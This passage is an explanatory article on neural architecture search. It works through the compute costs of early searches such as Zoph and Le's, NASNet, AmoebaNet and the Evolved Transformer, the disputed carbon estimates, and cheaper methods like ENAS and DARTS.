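# Neural Architecture Search, the 355 GPU-Years of GPT-3, and Whether Compute Limits Automated AI Research

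## What is neural architecture search, and how is its cost counted?

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automatic design of neural networks. A program proposes designs, trains and tests them, and uses the results to decide what to propose next. When its budget runs out, it returns the best design it has found. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) dates the first attempts to the late 1980s. NAS drew wide interest only in 2017, after a search based on reinforcement learning ran on 800 processors for weeks and found networks that could compete with the best human designs.

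Neural architecture search automates one task in AI research, designing the network, from proposing the first candidate to choosing the final design. The computing power each search used is also on record, often including the chip model and the number of days, so this is one of the few cases where we can put numbers on automated research that runs short of computing power.

### Architecture and weights

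A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and passes them through layers that multiply and add them in a fixed pattern to produce a prediction. The architecture is that pattern, including which operations the network performs, their order and sizes, and how they are connected. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the network multiplies the values passing through it by. A person or program chooses the architecture before training begins. Training then sets the weights by running many examples through the network and adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

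A model's architecture takes far less space to describe than its weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the architecture of Beam, a language model from the company Reflection, in a table of about twenty lines, including its 52 layers and the 256 interchangeable sub-networks, or "experts", in most of them. Beam has 501.3 billion weights.

An architecture can also be reused without its weights. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, to search for a good small module, which they called a cell. They then stacked copies of the best cell into a bigger network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and trained all the weights from scratch.

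This is why comparing two designs normally means training both. Before training, the weights are random and the network's predictions are worthless, however good the architecture is. White and colleagues write the problem as one optimisation inside another:

> choose the architecture *a* that minimises L_val(w\*(*a*), *a*), where w\*(*a*) is the set of weights *w* that minimises L_train(*w*, *a*)

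L_train is the error on the training data, and L_val is the error on validation data, which the researchers keep out of training. The inner problem is an ordinary training run. The outer problem is the search, and each step of it requires solving the inner problem, so comparing a thousand architectures takes a thousand training runs in the plain version of the method.

Training each architecture once may not show which is better. Training starts from random weights, so the same architecture scores a little differently each time. Reflection's engineers found that they could distinguish the effect of a design change from this noise and from sampling noise only if it changed the computing needed to reach a given error by more than 5%.

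### The three parts of a search

The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) classifies methods by search space, search strategy and performance estimation, and most later work has adopted this division.

The search space is the set of all architectures that the program may propose. For example, a toy image network might have 5 layers in a row, each performing one of 4 operations: a small convolution (a filter that slides across the image), a large convolution, pooling (which merges neighbouring pixels) or nothing. The search space then contains 4⁵ = 1,024 architectures.

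Some real spaces are not much bigger. *NATS-Bench* (2020) includes one with 8 possible widths at each of 5 positions, or 8⁵ = 32,768 candidates. Dong and Yang's *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) has 5 possible operations on each of the 6 links among 4 nodes, or 5⁶ = 15,625 candidates. The researchers trained every candidate in both spaces so that others could test search methods by looking up the results in a table.

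That is possible only because these spaces were designed to be small. If the toy network grows from 5 layers to 20, the number of possible architectures rises from 1,024 to about 1.1 trillion. The number grows further if any layer can also receive the output of any earlier layer, a common feature of hand-designed networks. With 5 layers there are 6 such extra connections, each present or absent, which multiplies the count by 2⁶ = 64, to 65,536. With 20 layers there are 171, and the count passes 10⁶³. Published search spaces fall between these extremes. White and colleagues put the space of DARTS, a popular later method, at 10¹⁸ architectures and the cell space of Zoph and colleagues at 10³⁵.

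People still do much of the design work when they define the search space. Zoph and colleagues fixed the network's overall structure by hand and had their program choose from thirteen operations, which they picked because they were common in the literature. Such choices make good networks easier to find, but they also exclude any network that doesn't fit them, and Elsken and colleagues warn of this human bias.

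The search strategy is the rule that decides which candidate to try next. The simplest strategy is to pick at random. Another is to try the neighbours of the best candidate so far, which are the networks that differ from it in a single layer. In the toy space, every network has 15 neighbours. Every strategy has to divide its budget between refining the best designs it has found and trying different ones, since a search that stops exploring too early can get stuck among mediocre designs.

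Performance estimation is the method of judging a candidate. The simplest approach is to train the candidate in full and measure its accuracy on the validation data. A proxy takes less compute, for example by using a shorter training run, fewer examples or a smaller version of the network. Its scores can be inaccurate as long as they rank the candidates correctly, because the search only uses them to compare candidates. Elsken and colleagues cite evidence that the ranking can change dramatically when the proxy differs too much from the full evaluation.

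The division is imperfect but good enough for working out how the money is spent. White and colleagues point out that strategy and estimation merge into one process in "one-shot" methods, which train a single large network containing all the candidates.

### What a search costs

The usual unit of cost is the GPU-day. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does a great many multiplications and additions at once, and nearly all the searches in the literature ran on GPUs or similar chips. One GPU running for a day does a GPU-day of work, as do 24 GPUs running for an hour. A GPU-year is 365 GPU-days. The cost of a search is then:

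> total cost = (number of candidates evaluated × cost of evaluating one) + cost of retraining the winner

*Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that training one NAS-Bench-201 candidate on CIFAR-10 takes about 0.7 GPU-hours. If candidates in the toy space took as long, training all 1,024 would take 717 GPU-hours, or 30 GPU-days, while a strategy that found a good one after 100 tries would need about 3 GPU-days. Training all 15,625 candidates in NAS-Bench-201 once would take 456 GPU-days on CIFAR-10. It would take about 7 GPU-years on the benchmark's reduced version of ImageNet, where each candidate takes 4 GPU-hours. Even at 0.7 GPU-hours each, training every candidate in the DARTS space would take 80 trillion GPU-years, so any search of that space can evaluate only a tiny fraction of it.

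Repeated runs multiply the first term. NAS-Bench-101, an earlier table of results, covers 423,624 architectures. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) reports that each was trained three times at each of four training lengths, which makes 5.08 million trained networks.

The last term is included because the search has usually evaluated only small or partly trained versions of the candidates, so researchers must still train the chosen architecture fully before using it. This final training adds little to the total when the search runs many evaluations that each need a lot of compute, but it can become the larger part when each evaluation needs very little. The formula leaves out the compute used by the search strategy itself and by any searches that the researchers ran and discarded.

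### From GPU-days to arithmetic

A GPU-day measures how long a chip was busy. To measure how much work it did, researchers count floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second, but many authors write "FLOPS" for both the count and the speed, which causes confusion. A teraFLOP is 10¹² operations and a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵.

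Researchers often give large compute totals in petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) likens the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which is also an amount found by multiplying a rate by a time. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

One of the two ways to find the total compute for a training run is to count the operations that the network needs. For language models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a shortcut of about 6 FLOP per weight for every token, or fragment of text, in training. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition done with each weight when the network makes its prediction. The other four come from the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights.

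The other way is to start from the hardware, and for this one needs the utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that the program achieves. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines it as the observed FLOP/s of the model divided by the peak FLOP/s of all the chips. A worked case comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data whose authors trained language models on NVIDIA's H100 chips:

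- Each chip averaged 558 teraFLOP/s against a peak of 989, so utilisation was 56%.
- A full training run took 15,632 GPU-hours, which is 651 GPU-days or 1.8 GPU-years. On 128 chips that is about five days.
- 15,632 hours × 3,600 seconds × 558 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 3.1 × 10²² FLOP.
- Dividing by 8.64 × 10¹⁹ gives 363 petaflop/s-days.

When utilisation hasn't been measured, researchers have to estimate it. OpenAI assumed 33% for most GPU runs and tested that assumption on AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The hardware method, which uses the number of chips and days of training, gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and counting operations gave 0.0054. OpenAI warns that the hardware method can easily be off by a factor of 2, so the close match is partly luck.

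Beam shows how the guess can go wrong. The model uses 23.4 billion of its weights for each token, and it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the shortcut gives 6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 23.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reflection ran 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, which at their peak speed of 2,250 teraFLOP/s each would have produced 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The whole run therefore achieved about 13% of peak. Reflection's headline figure of 21% covers only steady running. Slow warm-ups after restarts brought the average down to 18%, and only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that the final model kept.

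### Why a GPU-day on one chip is not a GPU-day on another

The obvious reason is that GPUs differ in speed. The 2017 search ran on NVIDIA's K40, a chip from 2013. NVIDIA now sells the Rubin, whose peak speed is nearly a thousand times higher.

| Chip | Peak speed (petaFLOP/s) | Number format | FLOP in one GPU-day at peak | Source of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K40 | 0.0042 | 32-bit | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | OpenAI |
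| H100 | 0.989 | 16-bit | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ | *Deep Ignorance* |
| GB300 | 2.25 | 16-bit | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Rubin | 4 | 16-bit | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | NVIDIA |

Much of that increase comes from the number format. Modern chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits, at some loss of precision. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the Rubin's peak is 0.13 petaFLOP/s, only about 31 times the K40's. In NVIDIA's 4-bit training format, the Rubin's peak is 35 petaFLOP/s.

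A newer chip can do less work than an older one if its utilisation is low. An H100 in the *Deep Ignorance* runs, at 56% of peak, did 0.56 petaflop/s-days of work per day. A GB300 training Beam at a steady 21% of peak did 0.47, although its peak is more than twice as high. Beam is a sparse model spread over thousands of chips, which probably makes high utilisation harder to reach. Its pretraining took about 369 GPU-years, close to the 355 that people quote for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but involved far more arithmetic.

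Comparisons between searches have the same problem. Zoph and colleagues used 2,000 GPU-days, about one-eleventh of the 22,400 used in the 2017 search (their footnote has "GPU-hours", but 800 chips for 28 days is 22,400 GPU-days). After allowing for their newer P100 chips, they put the real gain at about sevenfold, which implies that one P100 did the work of roughly 1.6 K40s.

One remedy is to convert everything to a single reference chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. One Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specifications. A chip that has to wait for data from its memory or from other chips benefits little from a high peak speed. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for chips that run trained models,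 which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

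## How did the first searches work, and why did they take thousands of GPU-days?

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, ran the search that occupied 800 K40 chips. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), they trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. Three later Google searches, NASNet, AmoebaNet and the Evolved Transformer, changed the search space, the search strategy or the task. All four searches trained thousands of candidate networks separately, which used nearly all of the computing power.

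### Designing a network one choice at a time

The controller was a small recurrent network, a kind that produces a sequence one item at a time and uses each item as input for the next. Its output described an architecture as a list of choices. For each layer of an image network, it chose a filter height and a filter width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each) and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). It also decided, for every earlier layer, whether to feed that layer's output into the new one. A 15-layer network therefore required 45 choices among four options and 105 yes-or-no choices, giving 4⁴⁵ × 2¹⁰⁵, or about 5 × 10⁵⁸, possible descriptions.

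Each choice was a random draw. The controller computed a probability for every option, say 40% for a filter height of 3, and picked one accordingly, so the same controller could produce many different architectures. The search then repeated four steps:

1. The controller draws a complete architecture.
2. A GPU trains that network from random weights on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).
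3. The program measures accuracy on 5,000 other images, takes the best value from the last five epochs and cubes it. The result is the reward.
4. The program adjusts the controller's weights so that choices from high-scoring candidates become more likely.

Cubing widens the gaps between good candidates. Accuracies of 92% and 85% are 0.07 apart, but their cubes, 0.779 and 0.614, are 0.165 apart.

Adjusting the controller is the hard part. Ordinary training calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. Here a series of random draws and an entire training run lie between the controller's weights and the reward, which rules that calculation out. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule from 1992 that needs only the rewards and the controller's own probabilities:

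> ∇J(θ) ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) × (Rₖ − b)

J(θ) is the expected reward for a controller with weights θ, and the formula estimates how to change θ to increase it. The sum over k covers the m candidates in a batch, and the sum over t covers the choices that make up each candidate. P is the probability the controller gave to choice aₜ, given the earlier choices, so ∇ log P is the change in the weights that would make that choice more likely. Rₖ is the candidate's reward, and b is a baseline, a running average of earlier results.

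Suppose the baseline is 0.70. A candidate with 92% accuracy scores 0.079 above it, so the update makes each of its choices a little more likely. A candidate with 85% accuracy scores 0.086 below it, so its choices become less likely. The rule gives all the choices in a network equal credit or blame, including those that made no difference, so only the average over many candidates shows which choices help. Zoph and Le note that the estimate is right on average but very noisy, and they subtracted the baseline to reduce the noise.

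To get enough candidates, the search ran 100 copies of the controller, each training 8 networks at a time, on a total of 800 GPUs. Each GPU trained about 16 networks in turn, for a total of 12,800. The first candidates had 6 layers, and the depth rose by 2 layers after every 1,600 candidates, so the networks proposed before the controller had learned much took the least compute to train.

The simplest version of the search found a 15-layer network with a test error of 5.50%. People usually quote a figure of 3.65%, which Zoph and Le reached partly through manual changes. They inserted two pooling layers at fixed positions and had the controller design blocks of three layers, which gave a 39-layer network with an error of 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the error to 3.65%. The best hand-designed network they considered comparable, a DenseNet, had an error of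 3.74%, although another DenseNet had already reached 3.46%.

They also used the controller to design the repeating unit of a recurrent network that predicts the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The controller tested 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible designs. The best one reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the previous record (perplexity measures how uncertain the predictions are, so lower is better). *Neural architecture search with reinforcement learning*, a blog summary with the same title as the paper, reports that this search ran on 400 CPUs. It estimates that automatic design took about 15,000 times the usual compute, which is roughly the number of networks trained.

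### What 12,800 training runs cost

Zoph and Le did not publish a running time. They wrote only that training one candidate "can take hours". The figure of 28 days comes from the NASNet paper a year later, which both of them co-wrote. Dividing the total by the number of candidates gives the cost of each:

> 12,800 candidates × 1.75 GPU-days = 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 GPU-years on K40s

The controller had only two layers of 35 units, so training it almost certainly took a small share of the compute. Retraining the winning architecture, the last term in the compute identity, also took a small share, since it required only a few runs to tune the training settings and one long run.

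The first searches took thousands of GPU-days because a noisy learning rule needed thousands of results, and each result took 42 hours of a GPU's time. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) point out that the search wasted computation by training every network to get just one number and then throwing the weights away. They let candidates share weights instead.

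The amount of arithmetic is modest by current standards. At the 33% utilisation that OpenAI usually assumes, 22,400 K40-days is about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. A single H100 running at 558 teraFLOP/s, the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* runs, would do that in 56 days. Small image networks would probably not keep an H100 that busy, and its speed is for 16-bit numbers, but a handful of H100s could do in weeks what took 800 K40s a month.

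### NASNet searched for a block

A search over whole networks takes more compute as the networks get deeper and the images larger. To avoid this, Zoph and colleagues searched only for a cell, then stacked copies of it to build full networks, which they called NASNets.

A cell takes the outputs of the two cells before it as its inputs. The controller builds it in five blocks, with five choices for each block:

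- two inputs, from the cell's own inputs or the outputs of earlier blocks
- an operation to apply to each input
- a way to combine the two results, by adding them or placing them side by side

The controller designs a normal cell, which preserves the image's height and width, and a reduction cell, which halves them. This takes 50 choices, however deep the final network is. People then set the number of copies of the cells and the number of filters.

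The candidates could therefore be much smaller than the final network. During the search, each stack had only two normal cells between reduction cells, and each candidate trained for 20 epochs. Zoph and colleagues also replaced REINFORCE with a newer rule, proximal policy optimisation, which they found faster and more stable. After testing 20,000 candidates, they trained the top 250 to convergence and chose the best of those.

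The largest NASNet averaged 2.40% error on CIFAR-10 over five runs when trained on images with patches blanked out. On ImageNet, its top prediction was correct for 82.7% of images, 1.2 percentage points better than the best published hand-designed network and equal to an unpublished one.

> 20,000 candidates × 0.1 GPU-days = 2,000 GPU-days on P100s

So each candidate took 2.4 hours. It isn't clear whether the total includes retraining the best 250, which could have taken substantial compute. If each had trained for 600 epochs, as the finalists in the AmoebaNet work did, retraining would have added 150,000 epochs to the 400,000 in the search, probably on larger networks.

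### AmoebaNet replaced the controller with evolution

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, kept the NASNet search space and dropped the controller. Their program first trains a population of 100 random architectures. In each cycle, it picks 25 members at random and copies the most accurate. It usually changes the copy in one place, by rerouting one connection or replacing one operation, but occasionally leaves it unchanged. It then trains the new network, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member.

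The new idea was ageing, which means removing the oldest network. The usual method removes the worst network in the sample, so one that scores well can stay in the population for the whole search, even if noise in training made its score a lucky one. The top member of a population of 100 has a 22% chance of appearing in any sample of 25, and it becomes the parent whenever it appears, so if it never left, it could be the parent of about a fifth of all later candidates. Ageing removes it after 100 cycles, by which time it has produced about 22 copies. Its design lasts longer only if the copies also score well when they train from scratch. In small-scale tests, Real and colleagues found that ageing helped in most settings they tried, including an artificial problem in which noise was the only difficulty.

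Their best network, AmoebaNet-A, had a CIFAR-10 error of 3.34% with 3.2 million weights, compared with 3.41% for a NASNet of about the same size. On ImageNet, it reached 82.8% accuracy at about the size of the largest NASNet. Enlarging it to 469 million weights raised its accuracy to 83.9%, a record at the time.

> 20,000 candidates × 0.158 GPU-days = 3,150 GPU-days on K40s

The search used 450 GPUs for about a week, training each candidate for 25 epochs, which took 3.8 hours. Retraining the 20 best candidates for 600 epochs each probably added only about 8% to the compute. This retraining took 2.4% as many epochs as the search, but the networks were larger and needed perhaps three times as much compute per epoch.

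| Search | Candidates | Epochs each | Chips × days | GPU-days | Hours per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 50 | 800 K40 × 28 | 22,400 | 42 |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 20 | 500 P100 × 4 | 2,000 | 2.4 |
| AmoebaNet | 20,000 | 25 | 450 K40 × 7 | 3,150 | 3.8 |

NASNet and AmoebaNet used almost the same amount of compute when measured on the same chip. One P100 is equivalent to roughly 1.6 K40s, so NASNet's 2,000 GPU-days on P100s equal about 3,200 on K40s. Switching from a controller to evolution did not reduce the compute needed, because the search still had to train 20,000 candidates for hours each.

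The compute used by one search also understates the compute used by the research. To compare evolution fairly with a controller and with random choice, Real and colleagues ran each method five times at full scale. Fifteen searches at 3,150 GPU-days each come to about 47,000 GPU-days, or 129 GPU-years, more than twice what Zoph and Le's search used. They also tried 5 settings for evolution and 8 for the controller before these runs.

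### The published costs disagree

Three papers give running times for the 800-GPU search that differ by a factor of about nine. Zoph and colleagues report 28 days (22,400 GPU-days), and White and colleagues report two weeks (11,200 GPU-days). *EPNAS* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports 3 days on 800 GPUs (2,400 GPU-days) for an earlier search that is evidently the same one.

Counting operations gives a rough check. The 15-layer network had 4.2 million weights and no pooling or strides to shrink the image, so it used nearly every weight at each of the 32 × 32 pixel positions. That is about 8.6 billion FLOP per image, or 26 billion with the backward pass. Training on 45,000 images for 50 epochs then takes 5.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is 3.8 hours for a K40 at its peak speed. The three running times imply these averages per candidate:

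| Running time | Hours per candidate | Utilisation, if all candidates were like the 15-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4.5 | 85% |
| 14 days | 21 | 18% |
| 28 days | 42 | 9% |

Three days looks too short, but the check doesn't rule it out because many candidates were shallower than this one. The best reason to prefer 28 days is that Zoph and Le, who ran the search, published that figure under their own names.

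The same people also published conflicting figures for NASNet, so their authority doesn't settle everything. The main text of the NASNet paper gives 500 GPUs for 4 days, or 2,000 GPU-days, while its appendix gives 450 GPUs. Pham and colleagues, who again included Zoph and Le, put it at 450 GPUs for 3 to 4 days, or 1,350 to 1,800 GPU-days. The difference from 2,000 is small enough to be rounding.

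The NASNet footnote is more misleading because it mistakenly says "2,000 GPU-hours" instead of 2,000 GPU-days, which is 48,000 GPU-hours. Pham and colleagues converted their figure correctly, to between 32,400 and 43,200 GPU-hours. A reader who compared that range with the footnote would conclude that the two papers differed by a factor of at least 16.

These discrepancies change the apparent savings from searching for cells. If the first search took 28 days and NASNet took 2,000 GPU-days, searching for cells reduced the GPU-days by a factor of 11. If the first search took 3 days and Pham and colleagues' upper figure for NASNet is right, the reduction was only by a factor of about 1.3.

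### The Evolved Transformer and its carbon footprint

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) moved the search from images to translation. It looked for improvements to the Transformer, the 2017 design on which most language models build, by testing candidates on English-to-German translation. Training on that task takes much more compute than training on CIFAR-10.

They used evolution again, with two changes. They started the first population from the Transformer instead of random designs. They also used a method they called progressive dynamic hurdles, in which every candidate trained briefly and only those that scored well enough trained for longer. Google's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (2019) contrasts this with earlier searches, which gave every candidate the same resources.

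*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) quotes figures that show the saving. The search tried 15,000 candidates, and more than 13,000 of them failed at the first hurdle. Training all 15,000 for the full 240,000 steps would have taken 3.6 billion steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The search took 979 million, or 27% of that. Afterwards So and colleagues trained the 20 best for 300,000 steps each, which added 0.6% to the search's total.

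> 15,000 candidates × 0.09 TPU-days = 1,360 TPU-days

The search ran for 6.8 days on 200 TPU v2s, Google's own AI processors. Patterson and colleagues measured the chips' speed and estimated that the whole search took 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is close to the 2.7 × 10²¹ estimated above for Zoph and Le's search, which used more than sixteen times as many chip-days.

The search became famous for its carbon emissions. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, wanted researchers to pay attention to the energy they used. They had no public figures for the power consumption of TPUs, so they worked out what the search would have emitted on P100 GPUs in an average data centre:

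- The large version of the Transformer trains for 300,000 steps in 84 hours on 8 P100s. At that rate, 979 million steps take 274,120 hours.
- The 8 GPUs and the machine around them draw 1,515 watts. With 58% on top for cooling and other overheads, the search uses 656,347 kilowatt-hours.
- At the US average of 0.954 pounds of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, that makes 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes.

By their own comparison figures, this equals the lifetime emissions of about five cars, fuel included. Patterson and colleagues put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times lower. Their corrections work out as follows:

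| Correction | Divides the estimate by | Tonnes of CO₂ left |
|---|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues' estimate | – | 284 |
| The search trained the smaller, "base" version of the Transformer | 2.3 | 122 |
| Each step processed 4,096 tokens of text, not 32,768 | 8 | 15.2 |
| It ran on TPU v2s, not P100s | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Google's data centre had lower overheads | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Only part of the factor of 88 comes from a mistake. Strubell and colleagues assumed that the search trained full-size models, but So and colleagues had used a small proxy and scaled up only the best designs. That mistake accounts for a factor of 18.7. The remaining factor of nearly 5 arises because Strubell and colleagues chose to model an average data centre with P100s rather than the one Google used.

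They also underestimated the power drawn by a P100 and its share of the machine, putting it at 189 watts, while Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 271 watts for programs that included this search. With the higher figure, the search would have emitted about 22 tonnes on P100s in an average data centre, so the original estimate was about 13 times too high for that setting.

The table that Strubell and colleagues published contains a clue to the problem. Besides the GPU estimate, it lists the same search on a single TPU, at 32,623 hours and $44,055 to $146,848. That running time is almost exactly right because they based it on the smaller Transformer. They based the GPU estimate on the larger one, and it comes to 2.2 million GPU-hours and up to $3.2 million. Together, the two estimates imply that one TPU v2 did the work of 67 P100s, but Patterson and colleagues' figures put the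 ratio at 3.6.

The three people who wrote *The Evolved Transformer* all helped correct the estimate, and most of the group that corrected it worked for Google. The group had an interest in a low number, but it also had the records, and Strubell commented on its paper before publication. The group accepts some of the blame, since the details needed for a correct estimate were scattered across *The Evolved Transformer*. *Primer*, a 2021 paper on another architecture search, scales down the corrected figure to estimate its own emissions at 2.06 tonnes for 1,146 TPU-days.

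Newspapers and magazines also misreported the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training one model. Strubell and colleagues had listed the figure under the heading "Training one model", which probably contributed to the error. Researchers normally run a search once for a given task and search space, and anyone can reuse the resulting design. Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights. Patterson and colleagues estimate that this avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions compared with an ordinary Transformer, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

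## How was the cost cut from thousands of GPU-days to hours?

NASNet's search took 2,000 GPU-days on P100s. A few years later, *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2021) completed an ImageNet search in four hours on a single GTX 1080Ti, a gaming card. Researchers saved nearly all of this compute in evaluating candidates, not in retraining the winner. They let candidates share a training run, replaced separate trials with gradient steps, shortened the tests, and eventually scored networks without training them.

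All of these methods replace a candidate's true accuracy with an estimate, so their results depend on how well the estimate ranks the candidates.

### Measuring whether a cheap test ranks networks correctly

Suppose the true order of four networks, best first, is A, B, C, D, and a cheap test gives B, A, C, D. Two measures of rank correlation are common:

- Kendall's τ compares pairs. The four networks form six pairs, of which the test orders five correctly and one wrongly, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.
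- Spearman's ρ uses the number of places *d* that each of the *n* networks has moved. Here ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80.

Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ are both 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means the test orders three pairs out of four correctly. ρ is usually higher than τ on the same data, so a ρ from one paper and a τ from another are not comparable.

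A high correlation over a whole search space can also hide ranking mistakes among the best networks. These mistakes matter because a search is meant to find the best designs, so *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022) recommends measures that cover only the top of the ranking.

### Sharing one training run among all candidates

Efficient Neural Architecture Search (ENAS), by Pham and colleagues, reduces the compute needed to evaluate each candidate. In the toy space of 5 layers with 4 possible operations each, training every candidate separately would mean training 1,024 networks. ENAS instead builds one graph containing all 20 operations, 4 at each layer. Each candidate is a path through this graph. Two candidates with a large convolution in layer 3 use the same weights there, so training one partly trains the other.

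A controller like Zoph and Le's draws the candidates. The search alternates between two phases:

1. The program goes once through 45,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128. For each batch, the controller draws a candidate, and the program adjusts only the weights on that candidate's path.
2. The program freezes the weights and trains the controller, typically for 2,000 steps. The reward is a candidate's accuracy on one batch of validation images.

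The search repeated this 310 times, with 2,000 steps each time, so the controller received about 620,000 rewards, 48 times as many as in Zoph and Le's search. Each reward required one pass over a batch instead of 42 hours of training. At the end, the controller drew several candidates, and the program retrained the highest-scoring one from scratch.

The search for cells took 11.5 hours on one GTX 1080Ti. Pham and colleagues claim a reduction in GPU-hours of more than a thousandfold, though their own figures for NASNet imply a factor of about 2,800 to 3,800. Their network had a CIFAR-10 error of 2.89%, against 2.65% for a somewhat smaller NASNet. They attribute the gap to the fact that Zoph and colleagues, unlike them, fully trained many finalists before choosing one.

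Sharing weights also makes candidates' scores less reliable, because the same weights have to suit many networks at once. A candidate's score with shared weights differs from the score it would get with weights of its own, and Chen and colleagues describe the correlation between the two as poor. Relying on shared-weight scores can therefore lead a search to choose worse networks. In NAS-Bench-201, where the true accuracy of every network is known, a program drew candidates at random and chose among them by their shared-weight scores. Its choices averaged 87.66% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best network in the space reaches 94.37%.

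### Replacing separate trials with gradient steps

ENAS still has to try candidates one at a time, because an operation is either in the network or not, and ordinary training cannot adjust a yes-or-no choice. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, made the choice continuous. Their supernet runs every operation on every link of the cell and blends the outputs:

> ō(x) = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)

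Here o(x) is the output of operation *o* for the input *x*, and αₒ is a number that the search learns. The formula for pₒ, called a softmax, turns the α values into positive shares that add up to 1. Suppose a link has three operations, including a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged:

| Operation | α | Share p | Output | p × (output − blend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 1.0 | 0.506 | 2.0 | +0.44 |
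| Average pooling | 0.5 | 0.307 | 1.0 | −0.04 |
| Skip connection | 0.0 | 0.186 | −1.0 | −0.40 |

The blended output is 0.506 × 2.0 + 0.307 × 1.0 − 0.186 × 1.0 = 1.13. If a higher output would reduce the error, gradient descent changes each α in proportion to the last column. The convolution's α rises, and the skip connection's α falls the most. One step adjusts every choice in the cell at once, so the compute required no longer depends on how many separate candidates the search tries.

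The search then has to solve the same nested problem as before, with the numbers α in place of the architecture *a*. An exact solution would require training the supernet to the end after every small change in α, to find w\*(α), the weights with the lowest training error. Liu and colleagues take a single training step instead:

> w\*(α) ≈ w − ξ ∇L_train(w, α)

The gradient is with respect to the weights, and ξ is the step size. The program adjusts α to reduce the validation error at these look-ahead weights. It then adjusts the real weights using the training data, and repeats both steps.

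Liu and colleagues use a toy problem to show why looking ahead helps. Let L_train = (w − α)² and L_val = αw − 2α + 1. The best weight for any α is w = α, which turns L_val into (α − 1)², so the best α is 1. With ξ = 0, the search ignores the effect of α on the weight. The slope of L_val is then w − 2, and the search settles only when α and w are both 2, where the validation error is 1 instead of 0. With ξ = 0.5, one training step gives exactly w = α, and the search finds α = 1. In a real network, one step only approximates the best weights, but looking ahead still helped, reducing the error on CIFAR-10 from 3.00% to 2.76%.

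Using separate validation data also matters. When Liu and colleagues trained α and the weights together on all the data, the error rose to between 3.56% and 4.16%, probably because the architecture itself overfitted.

DARTS ran four searches, each taking a day on a GTX 1080Ti, and spent another GPU-day choosing among the results, for a total of 5 GPU-days. Many later comparisons, including Chen and colleagues', list DARTS at 1 GPU-day because they count a single run.

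DARTS needs a lot of memory because every operation on every link must run at once. To fit the supernet on one GPU, Liu and colleagues searched with 8 cells and 16 filters, then built the final network with 20 cells and 36 filters. The search also optimises a blend of operations, but the final network keeps only the two strongest inputs to each node, with one operation on each. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the blend and the final network may not match. Xiang, Dudziak and colleagues (2022) later found that the scores such methods use to choose operations predict accuracy poorly.

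### The collapse into skip connections

On NAS-Bench-201, DARTS chose a network with 54.30% accuracy, about 40 percentage points below the best. Chen and colleagues list the same figure for both versions of DARTS and for ENAS, with no variation between runs, so the searches probably ended at the same cell or equivalent ones.

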